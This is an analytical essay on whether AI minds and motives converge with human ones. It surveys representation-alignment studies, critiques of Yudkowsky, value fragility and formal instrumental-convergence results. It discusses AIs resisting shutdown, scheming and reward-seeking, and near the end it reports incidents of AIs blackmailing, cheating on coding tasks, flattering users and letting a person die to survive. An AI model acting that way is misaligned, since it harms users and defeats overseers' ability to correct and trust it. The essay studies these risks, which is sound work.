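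To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, then recalculated the best score. They repeated this many times to find how much similarity chance alone could produce, and counted only the similarity above that level. They did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure based on the overall geometry of the representations, but stayed near 0.85 for the count of shared neighbours. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are close to which, but not on the distances between them.

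*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) objects that 1,024 items are too few to test anything but broad categories. If a collection contains only two vehicles, both models will probably pair them. In a much larger collection, the vision model can reasonably pair a car with one photographed from the same angle, while the language model pairs its caption with one about the same make of car, so the two models choose different items.

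When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matched. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. When the researchers set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, whatever its size, the agreement between images and text held steady. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues think Gröger and colleagues had measured agreement on categories too.

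Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues had a language model write captions of up to 500 words for another set of images. Longer captions improved the match, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Vision and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement found between vision models on a measure that depends mostly on broad differences, but only 51–58% on one that compares the full ordering of similarities.

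They also tested whether language models still become more like vision models as they improve. When they judged the ability of 55 language models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the recent models no longer followed the original trend. The trend partly continued when they used two older tests, predicting text and choosing a sensible continuation, which are closer to what language models learn in pretraining.

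*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disagrees with Gröger and colleagues about scale. The neighbour count is local and ignores distances, while the measures that lost their trend are global and use distances, so the comparison had changed two things at once. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it links all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models share. Stronger models generally agreed more on this measure as well, even after the correction for luck.

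Agreement weakened when they also required the distances to match, but some of their settings were very strict. They gave each shared link a weight:

weight = exp(−|log *d*₁ − log *d*₂| ÷ τ)

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and τ sets the tolerance. If the link is 10% longer in one model than in the other, its weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, but less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01. So small differences in distance can produce a low score at the stricter setting.

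None of this settles what the networks are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers don't agree on this, and adds that similarity depends on the data used for the comparison as well as on the models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structures aren't enough to show that networks represent reality.

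### Comparing a model's concepts with a person's

To compare models with people, psychologists often use the *odd-one-out* task, in which a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains how the third object changes which similarities matter. Tomato and milk go together as food if the third object is a table, but if it is wine, milk and wine may go together as drinks.

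The main human dataset, THINGS, covers 1,854 objects. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), it contains 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people. The objects can form about 1.06 billion different triplets, so the dataset covers less than half a percent of them. Researchers estimate the rest by giving each object the list of scores that best predicts the choices people made.

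*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Du and colleagues found 66 dimensions in how people represent objects, and 66 in each of two AI models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as how closely an object relates to animals or how finely patterned it is. The models' dimensions aligned strongly with the human ones and with activity in brain regions that specialise in faces and places.

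Other comparisons have found limits to the similarity. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates that even a perfect model of human judgement would predict only about 68% of choices, because people disagree about many triplets. Guessing would get 33%. Concepts taken from language models scored below 68% and differed from people's mainly on visual properties, where we would expect a system that learned from text to fall short.

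A person's idea of a tomato stays much the same whether they list its features or compare it with other things. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) argues that this wasn't true of language models of the GPT-3 generation. One model's odd-one-out choices accounted for 80% of the variation in similarities derived from people's choices, but its concepts changed more with the form of the question than people's did. Newer models may be more consistent.

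### Does the likeness come from the world or from us?

A language model could group lions with tigers because the animals are alike, or because people write about them together. Comparing the model's groupings with people's can't show which explanation is right, since the model learned from text that people wrote.

Agreement among language models has the same problem. Koepke and colleagues gave six of them captions of images from the same category and compared how each model ordered the captions by similarity. Correlations between models from different families ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. But the models learned from heavily overlapping text, so these are not six independent results, and an error in the shared text could appear in all of them. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data would be enough to produce the broad match between images and text too.

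Some results in the original paper also suggest that human data matters. Huh and colleagues found that vision models trained on images with their captions matched language models better than other vision models did. Training these models further to sort images into fixed classes weakened the match. Huh and colleagues add that many researchers try to build systems that reason as people do, and that designs that suit existing computer chips have an advantage. Either could make AI models more alike, or more like us, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

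In their study of colour, networks that learned which colours occur together in photographs arranged them in roughly the same way as networks that learned from text, and both arrangements resembled human perception. This is weaker evidence than it first appears that the world itself produced the similarity, because human vision had already shaped the photographs. Engineers designed colour cameras around human eyes, which have three types of colour receptor, so ordinary photographs leave out the ultraviolet that bees can see.

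Edge detection is stronger evidence, because edges are prominent in natural images whoever is looking at them. But it is a very basic ability. To find out about more complicated ones, we would want to study a system that learned many tasks without using anything people had written, drawn or selected. Of the systems discussed so far, DQN, which learned to play Atari games, comes closest, and it played *Space Invaders* well without a human-like understanding of it. But people had designed the game, and Huh and colleagues expect convergence only in systems that do many different tasks.

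Most plausibly, the world accounts for some of the broad likeness, and human data accounts for much of the detail. Both causes are present in AIs trained largely on human text, so we can expect these AIs to share many of our categories without knowing how much each cause contributes. The proportions would matter if developers began to train AIs mainly on the AIs' own experience, because only the likeness that comes from the world would then be likely to last.

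### Why a shared picture doesn't bring shared wants

An owl and the vole it is hunting both need to know where the vole is. If both get better at perceiving the field, their pictures of it will become more alike, but the owl will still want to catch the vole and the vole will still want to escape.

A representation determines which outcomes an agent can tell apart, but not which it prefers. Two agents that distinguish the same five outcomes could each rank them from best to worst in any of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. The tests of the Platonic hypothesis measure only which inputs a network treats as similar. They don't involve choosing between outcomes, so even a perfect score of 1 would not show what the network prefers.

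The pressures towards convergence are also weaker for goals than for beliefs. If an agent wrongly believes a bridge is sound, experience will correct the belief. No observation contradicts a desire for paperclips in the same way. Training on more tasks rules out inaccurate beliefs because they make an agent perform badly, but it rules out a goal only if that goal also hurts performance. An AI could score well for many different reasons, as with Carlsmith's schemers.

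Octopuses, crows and apes share many wants, such as finding food and avoiding injury, because their ancestors all had to stay alive long enough to reproduce. Solé and colleagues place AI systems across an agency gap from animals because AI systems don't have to maintain themselves. If an AI tried to stay in existence because that helps with most goals, as Bostrom expects, its final goals could still differ from ours.

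A model trained on human text probably understands a great deal about what people want, but that doesn't mean it will act in their interests. A con artist often understands what his victims want better than their friends do, and he uses that understanding to cheat them.

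## The argument that the AIs we can reach resemble us

Some critics of Yudkowsky's map accept that the space of possible minds is enormous, but expect AI developers to stay in a small part of it, close to human minds. We can reconstruct their argument in four premises:

1. AI development is incremental, so each new system is a modest change to earlier ones.
2. Development starts from human designs and human data.
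3. Because it starts there and moves by small steps, it stays near human minds.
4. Minds that are near ours in design are near ours in motives.

If all four premises are true, developers will mostly build AIs that want roughly what people want. None of the critics discussed here defends all four, and all of them accept that AI could be dangerous.

### Who holds what

In his 2010 reply to the Singularity Institute, Goertzel called it "reasonably plausible" that a mind chosen at random from all possible minds would be unfriendly, but he disagreed with the conclusions the Institute drew from this. He expected AI to approach human-level intelligence fairly gradually, and wanted developers to start with simple systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics along with their abilities. He thought people would pass on human values mainly by interacting with these systems,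 because the values are too vague and changeable to write down as a precise goal.

In a comment under *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience, wrote that he expected the first advanced AIs to fall within "some small envelope around current human mindspace", because minds come from culture and not from DNA. As evidence, he said that a clone of Einstein raised by wolves would become a clever sort of wolf in a human body. Another commenter replied that a wolf cub raised by Einsteins wouldn't become another Einstein, because it doesn't have the brain for it. Both are probably right about wolves, so an AI brought up on human culture might still lack whatever the human brain supplies.

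Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, gave a more detailed version based on *distillation*, which means training one neural network to imitate others from their recorded inputs and outputs. Human writing records some of the outputs of human brains, so he regards training on the internet as a partial distillation of human minds. He calls the width of the space of minds "completely irrelevant". But he claims only to have defeated Yudkowsky's argument that AIs will have the wrong aims by default, and says his own argument does not strongly assure that they will have the right ones.

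Cannell also recommends a critique by Quintin Pope, Belrose's co-author, that draws on deep learning. Pope objects that Yudkowsky draws the space as a sphere. Real data with many dimensions usually lie along thin, tangled strands with huge gaps between them, and hardly ever fill a sphere. Pope expects practical AIs to lie along such strands too, because few learning methods work well and few datasets are large enough. The brain and the best AI systems both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning, though most of the researchers who developed those systems weren't trying to copy the brain.

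Gyges compares the argument from a random mind to creationist calculations of the odds against a working protein, which have the same flaw as Salisbury's. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution can fairly easily make one from the other, however unlikely either would be to arise from scratch. Gyges argues that AI developers likewise start from human data and earlier systems rather than drawing a mind at random.

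This comparison explains how developers can reach a capable AI even though capable AIs are extremely rare among possible AIs. It is less informative about motives. Evolution kept producing working proteins because creatures with broken ones left fewer offspring. For developers to keep producing AIs with human-like motives, something has to remove the AIs that don't have them.

Gyges also argues that Yudkowsky's own case depends on a random draw, and treats a 2013 quotation as conclusive evidence. In it, Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" (a randomly chosen scale for ranking outcomes) would do nothing we find worthwhile. But Yudkowsky is describing what would follow from a random draw, and doesn't say there that developers will make one.

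### Incremental steps and sudden results

Patents and model family trees support the claim that AI development is incremental. Gyges finds it hard to see how an incremental process could suddenly go wrong unless researchers badly misjudge how far they have moved or how well they understand what they already have.

Researchers could easily make either mistake, because a training step that looks small can change a model's behaviour a lot. Suppose a model has four of the five skills it needs to carry out a fraud. Teaching it the fifth may take no more time or money than teaching it each of the others, but the model can't carry out the fraud until it has all five.

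The Singularity Institute was worried about a *hard takeoff*, in which an AI improves itself and quickly becomes far more intelligent. Goertzel thought this possible, but very unlikely before an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human. A hard takeoff could happen in small steps. An AI might make 1,000 changes to itself in a week, each no bigger than one that human engineers now make in a month. Small steps are reassuring mainly because people can examine each result before going on, and here they would not have time.

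### What a model learns from human writing

Cannell argued that language models are distilled human minds. His evidence was that they could write poems and code but struggled to multiply numbers, and that flattery and priming affected them much as they affect people. He says that he and others predicted this kind of likeness well in advance, which counts in their favour. But he was describing the models of 2023, and some of these likenesses are easy to remove. For example, developers can overcome a model's difficulty with multiplication by connecting the model to a calculator.

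Distillation also doesn't guarantee that a network works like its teacher. The network can match the teacher on every recorded example and still differ elsewhere, just as AND and copying *x*₁ agree on every input but one. Human writing is a very incomplete record of thought, because people write down only a small part of what they think and often choose what will make a good impression. A network could predict their words very well without producing them the way people do.

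The network also learns from the writing of a vast number of people, who want incompatible things. Cannell estimates that a person thinks at about 10 tokens per second, or roughly 10 billion tokens in 30 years, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, may have trained on 1,000 times as many. A model that learned to imitate all of these people could write as a devoted nurse or as a swindler, and imitation alone wouldn't determine which of their motives, if any, it would act on.

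Gyges points out that every approach that currently works needs so much data that developers would have to exclude all of language to keep out information about people. But not all training uses human writing. Gyges accepts that pure mathematics, and perhaps some training in which AIs compete against each other, have nothing human in their objectives. A developer can pretrain a model on human text and then give it a great deal of this other training, so starting from human text doesn't ensure a human-like result.

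### How far small steps can lead

Suppose a mind has many yes-or-no traits, and that at each step of development every trait has a 1% chance of flipping to its opposite. A trait that flips twice is back where it started, so after *n* steps the share of traits that differ from the original is

share changed = (1 − 0.98ⁿ) ÷ 2

Each step changes no more than about 1% of the traits. After 5 steps, about 5% have changed, and the design is still very like the original. After 100 steps, about 43% have changed. A mind drawn at random would differ on 50%, so hardly any of the original likeness is left.

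Now suppose that something tends to restore the original traits, so that a changed trait has a 9% chance of changing back at each step. The share of changed traits then levels off at 10%, and the design stays near its origin whether it takes 100 steps or 100,000. The share holds steady at 10% because 1% of the unchanged 90% change at each step while 9% of the changed 10% change back, and each of these amounts is 0.9% of all traits.

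Development can also push traits away from the original. If developers prefer the changed version of every trait and never let one change back, 63% of the traits differ from ours after 100 steps, more than in a random draw.

So small steps keep a design near its starting point only for a short time, unless something holds its traits in place. It also matters which traits are held. Suppose 90% of a mind's traits concern how it thinks and the other 10% concern what it wants. Something holds the first group in place, so only 10% of those traits have changed after 100 steps. Nothing holds the second group, and 43% of those have changed. Only about 13% of all the mind's traits are then different, so it would seem quite close to ours if we measured only overall distance, although its motives would be nearly random.

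### What holds an AI's traits in place

Human text is probably the strongest influence. A new model pretrained from random parameters learns again from what people wrote, and doesn't directly inherit the changes its predecessor accumulated. Pretraining therefore acts like the tendency to restore traits in the example, at least for traits that writing reveals.

The argument weakens if developers replace human text with text from earlier models. Suppose every training run adds one unit of difference from whatever text the model learns from, always in the same direction. If all the text is human, each model differs from us by one unit. If half of it comes from the previous model, successive models differ from us by 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, never exceeding 2. If all of it comes from the previous model, they differ by 1, 2, 3 and so on, without limit. So even a moderate share of human text in every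 generation could keep models from drifting far from us.

Reinforcement learning constrains the traits that affect the score. Human raters tend to favour answers that seem helpful and make sense to them. An automatic check on a proof or a program rewards whatever passes. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model's predictions. This also helps preserve the model's traits, but developers can reduce the penalty when they want bigger changes.

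Developers also choose which systems to release and build on, and they mostly want ones that people can understand and work with. Some of Yudkowsky's critics therefore say developers are deliberately aiming at minds like ours. A common reply is that developers grow AIs rather than build them. They design the training procedure, but nobody fully understands the network it produces. Developers can steer how a model behaves, and they hope its motives match that behavior.

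Dog breeding shows what this reply gets right. Breeders turned wolves into dogs without knowing anything about genes, and the results were far from random because they kept choosing the animals they liked. But breeders who chose dogs for flat faces also produced dogs that have trouble breathing, because they weren't selecting for healthy airways. Similarly, developers who choose models by their behaviour can end up with motives they didn't select for, if those motives don't show in the behaviour.

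Gyges answers that we never understand a technology perfectly before using it. An engineer can design a safe bridge without considering every possible arrangement of steel and concrete, and cars run although nobody can track every atom of burning gasoline. Researchers can also read the internal state of a neural network directly, which they can't do with a brain. This is an advantage, but researchers who have every number in a network are still far from knowing its goals.

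Bridge builders also learned from bridges that fell down. Whether AI developers can do the same depends on whether they would notice that an AI had the wrong motives before it could stop them, and whether it would let them correct it. People who say AIs are grown tend to expect only one chance with a superintelligent system. Their opponents reply that this assumes either a hard takeoff or an AI that resists correction.

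### A few designs can be far apart

Pope's strands may be thin, but they can still be long. A line has only one dimension, however many dimensions the space around it has, and it can run from our minds to minds utterly unlike them. To show that practical AIs will resemble us, we need to know where they lie in the space as well as how small a fraction of it they occupy.

Pope relies partly on a result in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. This greatly reduces the number of directions the search can take. But if each of the 40 numbers had just ten distinguishable settings, there would still be 10⁴⁰ different networks, and the result doesn't show how differently they would behave.

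The same is true of the number of AIs that people will actually invent. Tens of thousands of researchers can produce only a finite number of designs in the near future, a tiny fraction of all possible designs. In the cube of robot designs from the beginning, however, the two designs 000 and 111 are as far apart as any two can be. A few laboratories using different data and rewards could likewise produce a small number of AIs that are very different from us and from one another. Most large laboratories now use similar methods and overlapping text, which is a better reason to expect similar AIs than the small number of designs.

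### Similar designs with different motives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with much of Cannell's picture but doesn't think it extends to motives. His *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022) contrasts two schools of thought. On the "Giant Universe" view, there are countless ways to build a general intelligence, and all human minds fall within a tiny part of the range of possible minds. On the "Unique Solution" view, there may be only one practical way to learn, plan and invent, in which case successful AIs will work much as brains do.

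Byrnes thinks people misunderstand each other because they don't separate the learning algorithm, the method a system learns by, from the trained model it produces. For the learning algorithm, he leans towards thinking there is only one solution. He points out that people have invented the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into frequencies, several times more or less independently. AI researchers have also developed some learning methods and only later found that the brain seems to use them, though he admits these examples are controversial.

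For trained models, he is closer to the Giant Universe view, because a learning algorithm needs a *reward function*, a rule that determines which results count as good. In people, he thinks, the hypothalamus and brainstem calculate most of it, so that pain counts as bad and sweet food as good. He argues that one brain-like algorithm, given 1,000 different reward functions, could develop 1,000 wildly different sets of desires. Developers can choose a reward function unlike that of any human or animal, such as one that rewards making paperclips. Changing a single plus sign to a minus sign in the reward function would make an AI seek what it would otherwise have avoided.

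This is a strong objection to the premise that closeness in design brings closeness in motives. It applies most directly to the kind of AI that Byrnes expects to succeed, which learns in a broadly brain-like way from its own rewards. A language model, by contrast, has learned a lot about how people behave before reinforcement learning starts. Pope adds that it's easier to train a tendency into a network when the data contains many examples of it. Human writing has a great many examples of people acting on ordinary values, and almost none of anyone devoted to a single bizarre goal. So a language model's motives may depend less on the reward function than those of an agent that starts from nothing, but nobody knows how much less.

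### How much of human motivation can an AI learn?

Whether the AIs we can reach resemble us depends partly on where our own motives come from. Byrnes reports that Cannell traces most of them to a few general drives, chiefly curiosity and *empowerment*, which means keeping many options open. On this account, children learn to want status rather than being born wanting it. They learn that other people's opinions determine what they are allowed to do, so they try to influence those opinions. Byrnes thinks evolution built in more separate drives, including one for status. Both agree that a full description of the human reward function might take thousands of lines of code.

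If Cannell is right, an AI with a few general drives might come to want many of the things we want, even if nobody copied our brains. But it might want them for itself. Two people who both want to be king fight because their motives are so similar. Cannell recognises this, and says that what matters is whether an AI pursues its own empowerment or ours. Human-like motives would make an AI easier to understand, but they would make it safe only if they included concern for people.

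Gyges notes that Yudkowsky has recommended making humans more intelligent, for instance by genetic engineering, before anyone goes further with AI. Yudkowsky appears to trust that modified people would keep human values. Gyges thinks it is inconsistent to see structure in the space of modified humans but ignore it in the space of AIs, and adds that very clever engineered humans might be harder to understand than AIs. Yudkowsky could reply that an engineered human would presumably keep most of the built-in human drives, while an AI trained on text would not start with them.

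### When almost right isn't enough

Even an AI whose motives were close to ours might produce a future we would hate. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile, meaning that some small changes to it would remove nearly all the future's worth. In one of his examples, a mind that shares all our values except our dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it for ever. In another, the missing value is contact with reality, so everyone ends up in a machine that simulates a happy life. Carlsmith examines Yudkowsky's claim in an essay from his series on otherness and control.

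A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose we have 100 units of effort to divide between fun and friendship, and the worth of the result is the square root of fun × friendship. An even split gives the maximum worth, 50. An AI that cares only about fun puts all 100 units into it, so the worth is zero. An AI that cares about both but gives fun slightly too much weight might split the effort 60 to 40. The worth is then √2,400, or about 49, a loss of only 2%.

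Both AIs have slightly wrong values in some sense, but one ruins everything and the other does almost no harm. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, with the related point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of slight difference, because each removes something altogether. Yudkowsky sometimes makes a stronger claim, for example that if you had an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and began to alter it at random, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly. We can't test this because nobody has such a definition.

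Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a general argument for fragility is *extremal Goodhart*, a version of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure often stops being a good guide once people try to maximise it. Two sets of values can favour the same ordinary choices. For example, the most fun holidays you could take this year may also be the best for your friendships. A superintelligent AI could choose from a far larger range of possibilities, including ones where people have endless fun and no friends. The argument is that the two sets of values stop being correlated across this larger range, so the AI's favourite outcome will be worth no more to us, on average, than one picked at random.

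This reintroduces the random draw. An AI with nearly human values doesn't choose its favourite outcome at random, and we can treat that outcome as random for our purposes only if it has lost all connection with our own values. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight and that its supporters need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down.

Byrnes and Cannell disagree about a case of this kind. Cannell has proposed an AI that maximises humanity's empowerment, since people with many options can pursue whatever they value. Byrnes replies that such an AI might find that automatic contracts work better than trust, and remove our feelings of friendship to give us more options. Cannell answers that the AI could also have a direct model of what people want in the short term, and a cautious idea of humanity that would stop it changing us too much. This adds protections for particular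 human values, so he partly concedes that a goal that only approximates them isn't enough.

### If fragility condemned people too

Goertzel doubts that human value is especially fragile, because it has changed a great deal over time and takes many forms today. This is good evidence that people can live with differences in values, but weaker evidence about living with a superintelligence, because no past society had the power to rearrange everything to suit one version of its values.

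Another objection, from Carlsmith, is that the extremal Goodhart argument applies to humans as well as AIs. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience for ever, or with living in a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, a future built on their values would be nearly worthless. Similarly, classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness overall, and negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering, give the same advice about most everyday problems. But with unlimited power, the former might fill the universe with bliss and the latter might leave it empty.

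Yudkowsky could reply that people would come to agree if they thought about their values for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. People have similar bodies, genes and ways of growing up, which AIs lack, so we should expect them to differ less from one another than from an AI. But we don't know how small a difference in values must be for extreme optimisation not to make it disastrous. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would produce a much better future than a paperclip maker would. If so, an AI could also have somewhat different values from ours without causing disaster.

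The objection also assumes that one agent takes control of everything and maximizes a fixed goal. An AI with the same mistaken values would do less damage if it accepted correction, had to bargain with people and other AIs, or had wants that could be satisfied. In the fun and friendship example, an AI that cared only about fun but was content with 60 units of it would leave 40 for people to spend on friendship, and the worth would again be 49.

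## What this allows us to predict about an AI's motives

How much harm an AI with the wrong motives would do depends on what those motives are, so we would like to predict them before anyone builds it. People have tried four main approaches, which rest on different assumptions.

| Basis | Assumption | Typical prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw of goals | We know nothing about how the AI gets its goals | It will keep its options open and avoid shutdown |
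| The pressures of training | An AI comes to want what raised its score, or something close to it | It will chase high scores and approval |
| Human writing | An AI takes on a character it learned from text | It will act like a recognisable kind of person, good or bad |
| Its differences from people | We can judge which differences are dangerous | It may have strange motives and still be safe |

### If an AI's goals were random

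Agents with very different goals may still make the same choices, so we may be able to predict some of what a randomly chosen AI would do. Bostrom had suggested, for example, that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay in existence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this suggestion in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* using a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which an agent moves among a fixed set of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

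Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off or stay on and settle in one of three rooms. It tries to maximize its average reward over unlimited time, so only the outcome it ends up with matters. Suppose the four outcomes get the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. "Off" gets the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, and in the other 18 the robot does best by staying on. With 999 rooms, "off" would be the best outcome in only one of every 1,000 orders.

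Turner and colleagues prove results of this sort by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes "off" the best outcome, exchanging the rewards for "off" and one of the rooms makes it best for the robot to stay on. With three rooms there are three such swaps, which is why 18 arrangements of the rewards favour survival and only 6 favour shutdown. The method works whatever the reward values are. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour survival, they mean that among all the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favour survival as favour shutdown. The same argument applies to the video game Pac-Man. Walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possible end points, so most reward functions make it best not to die at once, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

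They also define an agent's *power* in a given state as, roughly, the best reward it can reach from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If every outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach any of *n* outcomes has a power of *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 1/2 for one outcome, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three.

The meaning of "most" depends on the measure, as it did for possible minds. Turner and colleagues count every rearrangement of a reward function equally, though they say in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some than others. They also point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their theorems cover only optimal behaviour in a finite world that the agent can fully observe, and real systems rarely learn optimal policies.

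*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later removed one of these restrictions by extending the results to many agents that don't choose optimally, provided that changing some parameter can redirect them towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained systems and predicts that they will tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward function that developers used in training. Counting reward functions can't establish whether training produces an AI that optimises this function.

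In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts the random draw for the sake of argument but still reaches weaker conclusions about an AI's motives than Bostrom did. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia who assigns a random value to every way the world could turn out. All the values have the same average, each is as likely to be above it as below it by any given amount, and knowing some of them tells us nothing about the others. If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. A robot that could go to only one room if it survived would therefore be as likely to prefer shutdown as survival.

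Gallow does find three biases. One is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance, when there are at least three acts to choose from and the random values follow a bell curve. The value of an act with one certain result is a single random number, while the expected value of an act with four equally likely results is an average of four such numbers. That average varies only half as much, so the act with four possible results is less likely to be the best available, and also less likely to be the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia's chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

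Sia also tends to make choices that lead to more choices. Suppose there are ten prizes and she sees one each day. She can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. The first prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so she will wait nine times in ten. For a similar reason, she tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her take the first prize. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping her desires, so if all three are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps them two times in three.

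These biases don't amount to a drive to survive. In another example, Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so Sia will usually play, even though she would have only a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds.

Gallow found no general bias towards the other things on Bostrom's list, which include resources, technology and greater intelligence. He points out that something can be useful to an agent without being worth the effort to get. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an AI could want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek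 power and still care a little about people in other states.

Philosophers disagree even about desire preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin says in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's also need an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal.

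Even where all these results hold, they mostly concern what an AI would do, and we can infer little from them about what it would want. People also try to stay alive and keep their options open, but if nearly every goal gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown, an AI's resistance is almost no evidence about whether its goals are human-like.

### What training rewards

Nobody chooses an AI's goals at random, so it may be more useful to ask what its training rewarded. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models. Animals had to survive and reproduce in a dangerous world, often in groups. He thinks this gave them fear, anger and disgust, strong drives for power and status, and a great deal of mental capacity for dealing with friends and rivals.

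Karpathy says a kind of commercial evolution shapes language models, rather than the biological evolution that shaped animals. Most of a model's training rewards it for imitating human text, which makes it what he calls a "shape shifter". Reinforcement learning then rewards it for completing tasks, and he thinks this creates an urge to guess what a task is really testing in order to collect the reward. Companies also compare versions of a chatbot by how many people use them each day, which favours versions that flatter users.

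Karpathy's post is a short list without experiments, but it makes specific predictions. It predicts that models will exploit the way their tasks are scored and tell users what they want to hear. It also predicts less of an urge to dominate a group or defend a territory, except where a model has picked it up from human text, which Karpathy admits makes the picture less clear.

A desire for high scores might be fairly easy to accommodate. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* calls some form of reward-seeking the most notable candidate for an unintended motive, and recommends that developers consider satisfying it. If an AI wants a high score from a grader, the developer can give it one, as long as the AI hasn't behaved dangerously and doing so doesn't make it less useful. An AI with this motive would resemble the one in the last section that was content with 60 units of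 fun.

As with Carlsmith's schemers, though, a model can earn high scores without wanting them for their own sake.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make this problem central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare training with evolution, which favoured people who found enough to eat. A taste for sugar and fat helped our ancestors do that, and today it makes us like ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. They expect an AI's wants to be just as hard to predict from its training, and therefore very unlikely to match ours.

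To reach that conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares must also show that good motives are rare among those training might produce, because an AI whose wants we can't predict may still want something good. In a passage their critics quote, they say many possible goals could make an AI enjoy acting nice, and most of these would turn out badly if the AI pursued them hard. This argument relies on counting goals, so it has the same weakness as the strict argument about schemers.

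Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison with evolution altogether. They have an interest in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics, they say, think its work will destroy the world. They mainly argue that natural selection can change only genes, which contain none of what a person learns during life. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and a brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so evolution can't set each connection separately. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly, so Barnett and colleagues compare it to learning within one lifetime. For example, a child raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will probably think so too.

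The example is reasonable, but the child starts with human drives, including whatever makes children care what the people around them think. If Byrnes is right that evolution built many such drives into us, the same lessons might have a different effect on a learner without them. Gradient descent can adjust every parameter, but only to improve behaviour on the training examples, and different motives may produce that behaviour equally well.

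The critics make a stronger case when they examine the evidence for alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AIs blackmailed someone, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users, encouraged delusions, and chose to let a person die in order to survive. They also mention Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, which made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that Hitler was a human being, and that all of these bad behaviours are recognisably human and rare.

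Barnett and colleagues also complain that the theory can't fail a test, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't count an AI's friendly behaviour as evidence that it is friendly. By that reasoning, they say, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. But developers train an AI repeatedly until it gives friendly answers, while nobody trained the coworker to bring cookies. Suppose a friendly AI would give a friendly answer 99% of the time, and an unfriendly one with the same training would do so 98% of the time. A friendly answer then raises the odds that the AI is friendly by only about 1%. We should weigh bad behaviour just as carefully. If Yudkowsky and Soares learn something from each bad incident, they should also learn something each time an AI could misbehave in a new situation and doesn't.

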